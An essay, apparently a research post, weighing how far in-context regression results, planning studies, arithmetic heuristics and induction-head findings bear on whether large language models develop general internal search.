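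The best recent measurement is seven steps, which GPT-5.4 managed in tests by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues call pretrained models "surprisingly limited" compared with small networks that Saparov and others trained on gradually harder problems. Those networks were nearly perfect at 15 steps or more within a single forward pass. Transformers can therefore learn to look much further ahead internally than they do from ordinary pretraining.

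Hanna and Ameisen suggest why. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model does continue from its own output, which may put more pressure on it to plan. But if it can write out its reasoning, it may learn to plan there rather than internally.

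Training can also encourage look-ahead directly. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model feed its internal vectors back into itself for several steps before writing a token, and trained these steps to predict upcoming tokens. Accuracy on full-sized Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% with ordinary training to 35.5%. Adding pause tokens without this training made no difference. The researchers designed this look-ahead, so it isn't evidence that models develop it by themselves, but it would let a model plan for longer between one readable token and the next.

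Frontier models finish long tasks largely by reasoning in text, so each forward pass only has to find a sensible next step. Success on a long task is therefore poor evidence of a long internal plan. The text may also be an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen mention cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned for a particular answer and its written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached that answer.

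## How far the regression results should move an estimate

The findings in chess, Sokoban and language models bear on general search more directly than the regression results do, but the regression results may still be some evidence for it. They should raise an estimate that large models develop general search only to the extent that they were more likely if large models do than if they don't. Small transformers might have learned to fit regressions by gradient descent in either case.

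### Two readers who start at 30%

The numbers in this example are pure invention and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 30% to the claim that large models develop general search. This reader thinks that the regression result had a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.88 ≈ 0.32

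The estimate rises from 30% to about 32%. The result affects the estimate only through the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.12. If they had been 0.19 and 0.17, the result would have been very surprising, but the estimate would still have risen to about 32%.

Another reader also starts with a 30% probability for general search, but assigns 30% to narrow optimizers such as regression solvers and 40% to the hypothesis that networks cannot learn any internal optimizer. The regression result rules out this last hypothesis. If the result was equally likely under the other two, they stay equal, and general search rises to 50%.

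The whole increase comes from the doubt that the result removed, as a comparison with a less doubtful reader shows:

| | No internal optimizer | Only narrow optimizers | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful reader, before | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Doubtful reader, after | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Less doubtful reader, before | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| Less doubtful reader, after | 0% | 68% | 32% |

A 40% doubt about neural networks in general was hard to justify even in 2022, because recurrent networks had learned optimization algorithms by 2019. Removing that doubt also justifies a large update only once. Anyone who already knows about the Sokoban network no longer has the doubt, so a regression paper can't change their estimate much.

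### An existence proof

Doubt about transformers in particular was more reasonable. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished online essay, gives two reasons for it. One is that optimization algorithms are loops, and a transformer must store each round of a loop separately because its layers don't share weights. The other is essentially the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, which is that gradient descent doesn't tend to build a structure whose parts are useful only in combination.

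The essay's author then found the regression results, decided that they refuted this argument, and stopped writing. The author later changed their mind again, because the results concerned an odd variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very specific problems.

The single-layer result hardly bears on whether large models develop general internal search, because a single layer contains no loop. But von Oswald and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network with separate weights in each layer, and it still closely matched five rounds of GD++. Training can apparently store the rounds of a loop in separate layers, at least if every round helps by itself, as each gradient step does in regression.

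The argument that some parts of search help only together still holds. Recognizing a dead end, for instance, is of little use to a network that can't produce an alternative. The Sokoban network learned to do both, but it is recurrent, and the essay explicitly excludes networks that reuse their weights.

People who favour a large update also argue that if training produces optimizers in small networks without anyone asking for them, it might do the same in large ones. Training rewarded the regression networks only for accurate predictions, and the equation solver that Lutz and colleagues trained even found a method its developers didn't know. However, least squares is an optimization problem by definition, so rewarding accurate answers to it comes close to asking for an optimizer.

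In one online exchange, a reader extended the existence proof to language models, claiming that transformers seem to take a gradient step on an abstracted version of the problem, relying mostly on abstractions from pretraining. Another participant doubted that this was true of anything but toy models on toy tasks, mentioned the missing nonlinearity in the attention, and got a list of further papers in reply.

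The *'attention ≈ SGD' directory*, on the website of the writer Gwern, contains much the same list (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent). It includes eight papers by Garg, Akyürek, Mahankali, Fu, Giannou, Ding, Dai and Xie, each with colleagues. Multiplying the odds by 1.12 for each paper would raise the first reader's estimate from 30% to about 51%, but it would count nearly the same evidence several times. Two of the titles specify "linear models" and another "simple function classes", and after one such result, the next is not very surprising. Fu and colleagues also argue against plain gradient descent, and the paper by Dai and colleagues has serious problems.

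### The pressure towards compact and general solutions

An existence proof shows only that something can happen. To expect general search in large models, a reader also needs a reason why training would favour it. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth argues that training favours compact solutions because a solution that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. For example, if a network had 100 weights that could each be 0 or 1, a solution that fixes 20 of them would leave 2⁸⁰ possible settings, about a thousand times as many as the 2⁷⁰ left by a solution that fixes 30.

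If the training data contain many different problems, one general method can be more compact than a separate rule for each. On this view, the same pressures favour retargetable search, because it can call itself on subproblems. The commenter Thane Ruthenis added that real-world agents often face situations for which they can't have memorized a response, which directly favours generality.

The regression experiments offer some support for the generality part of the claim. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, their networks moved from averaging over stored tasks to a method that worked on new ones. But the general argument about compactness predates these experiments. A reader who finds that argument convincing should have started with an estimate above 30%, and shouldn't count it again after reading the regression results.

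### Why the result was likely anyway

The clearest reason for a small update is the theorem that one gradient step is the best a single layer of linear self-attention can do on these problems. Successful training should therefore produce that step whether large models search for plans or only use rules of thumb. The probability of the result is close to 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1.

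Finding gradient descent in regression, a task it is known to solve, is much less surprising than finding it in half of a random sample of everything people do with text would be. Regression suits this research because mathematicians already know how to solve it, so researchers can compare a network's predictions with those of gradient descent, ridge regression or Newton's method. These methods largely agree on easy problems, and any accurate network will resemble at least one of them.

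Researchers can recognize only algorithms they have thought of, and most of Hagiwara's small networks solved regressions by a method nobody has identified. Failing to recognize a search algorithm in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

Large models can also store many rules of thumb. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated whether language models do arithmetic that way. Column addition is a compact, general algorithm, so if training strongly favoured such algorithms, arithmetic would be a good place to find one. The researchers gave four models, including Llama3-70B, prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with no solved examples. They replaced parts of the activations with those from a different calculation to see which parts affected the answer.

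The identified components accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on these prompts. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. One of these neurons responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the probability of numbers ending in 8. Then only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both, and a few more rules of this kind would single out the correct answer, 158.

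Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns like these, and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". These heuristics already explained most of the model's behaviour early in training, so they don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm. The result is strong evidence that training doesn't always produce a compact algorithm. But it covers only numbers up to 1,000 in this model, and a collection of rules might work less well on more varied problems.

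On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gives a reason to expect search instead: it is relatively simple and generalizes well.

### The dispute about the cost of search

Ivan Vendrov questioned this expectation in 2022, arguing that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. Vendrov used "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. Search is attractive to programmers because they can write it in a few lines, and their time usually costs more than a computer's. But a network has fixed layers and memory, and training favors the weights that make the best use of them. Computation used to evaluate bad candidates can't be used to improve a direct rule.

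Comparing candidate plans also achieves little if the model can compare only a few. Choosing the best of ten provides about 3.3 bits of optimization, and choosing the best of a million provides about 20. The rest of the chosen plan's quality depends on how good the proposed plans are.

According to johnswentworth, this objection relies on too narrow a view of search, since people mostly plan with heuristics. Many of these heuristics depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. For someone with little free time, looking for a gap in the calendar is a good first step in planning a workout, a meeting or a trip to the cinema. A network could learn such heuristics once and reuse them for many goals, so general search would need much less computation.

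This partly convinced Vendrov, who commented that the post substantially raised their expectation of inner algorithms like A*, even though they need extra computation. But Vendrov thought that the recursive structure of search would favour it only in recurrent networks, and still rejected the argument about compactness. In Vendrov's view, large networks generalize because weight decay favours small weights, and a network with small weights need not have a short description. Vendrov argued that if training found compact programs, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but put the practical limit at the time at about 2.

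Lucius Bushnaq replied that even a factor of 2 would mean a lot of freedom in the weights. The free directions may also involve many weights at once, so developers can't necessarily remove them by deleting individual weights. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and low complexity go together after all, and Vendrov said such a result could change their mind.

The regression results can't settle this dispute, because they don't test whether training favors search over direct rules. Least squares has a compact solution method that also takes little compute and never evaluates and rejects candidates. Vendrov's argument also allows for other kinds of inner optimization, such as a few gradient steps. For a reader who already believed that networks can learn optimizers, raising the estimate by a few percentage points is therefore about right.

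### Judging a complex system by a simple one

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. They study rats because they can't deliberately expose people to a suspected poison. But rats are a good guide only if they resemble people in the relevant ways, and checking this seems to require the knowledge about people that researchers lack. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

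Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the circle with a chain of causes. Suppose an experiment shows that X causes Z, and Z causes Y. To find out whether the result applies to another population, researchers could check both steps there. But then they would know that X causes Y in that population and wouldn't need the experiment. In the same way, anyone who knew exactly how a language model learns from its prompt would not need to infer it from a regression network.

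Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms at a few intermediate steps, which he calls comparative process tracing. His example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Liver cancer is more common among people exposed to aflatoxins, but many of these people also have hepatitis B, which itself causes liver cancer.

Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase is similar in all of them. In the second, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the product then binds to DNA and leads to a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore establish that the rat is a better model than the mouse without giving people the poison.

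The best steps to compare are those where a difference is likely and would matter. Ideally, such a step is also close to the outcome, and the whole effect must pass through it. If the mechanisms match there, differences at earlier steps matter much less.

In the stacked regression construction, the network joins each input to its answer, computes the errors that remain, and uses them to correct the prediction. The errors are a better step to look for in a language model than the joining, since every later correction depends on them. If researchers found such errors, they could change one and check whether the prediction changed by the amount that gradient descent implies. Joining neighbouring tokens is a poor step to compare because many mechanisms begin that way, including induction heads and the graph-search network that Ma and Sojoudi analyzed.

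Comparing alternatives is the most informative step for identifying general search. A regression network has no such step, so even a perfect match between it and a language model would be little evidence about planning. The Sokoban network does compare routes, so it is a better toy model for studying general search.

Khosrowi notes that process tracing works less well for predictions. The aflatoxin researchers wanted to explain cancers that had already occurred. By contrast, if nobody in a region has ever received a free bed net, researchers can't learn from that region's data whether people would sleep under the nets or fish with them. Claims about what future models will develop are predictions of this kind, because nobody can examine a model that doesn't exist yet. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills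 local mosquitoes. Researchers could likewise test whether current models have the components that a general search would need.

### How well induction heads carried over

Induction heads are an example of a finding that researchers extended from small transformers to large ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using context. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability.

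Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so they argued that since many measurements changed smoothly with model size, the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

Induction heads did carry over to language models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), language models had to learn patterns in synthetic sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

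The importance of induction heads for learning from solved examples carried over less well to larger models, where function-vector heads matter more for this. Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, whereas Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten solved examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two types of head may also be related. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform a more abstract kind of induction and suggests that their outputs can be understood as function vectors.

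Khosrowi distinguishes populations that have different causal mechanisms from populations that share a mechanism whose effects are stronger in one than in another. Induction heads are closer to the second case, because large models have them but rely on them less for some tasks. Researchers have not yet established that pretrained language models contain a gradient descent mechanism at all.

Some parts of the regression circuit are common, however. Small regression networks join inputs to answers using heads that attend to the previous token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for such heads in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. In all four sizes, the heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, although their position in the network varied more than their timing. Trott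 suggests that induction heads are likely to generalize because keeping track of earlier tokens obviously helps to predict the next one. It is less obvious that a least-squares solver would help with ordinary text.

Architecture also affects how much a model relies on a mechanism. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that applies some layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models depend more on induction heads than the ordinary model does, especially for predicting tokens late in a text. In all three, removing function-vector heads still harms learning from solved examples more than removing induction heads does. So even if researchers found a regression solver in one large model, they would have to measure how much that model uses it and whether models with other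 designs use it as much.
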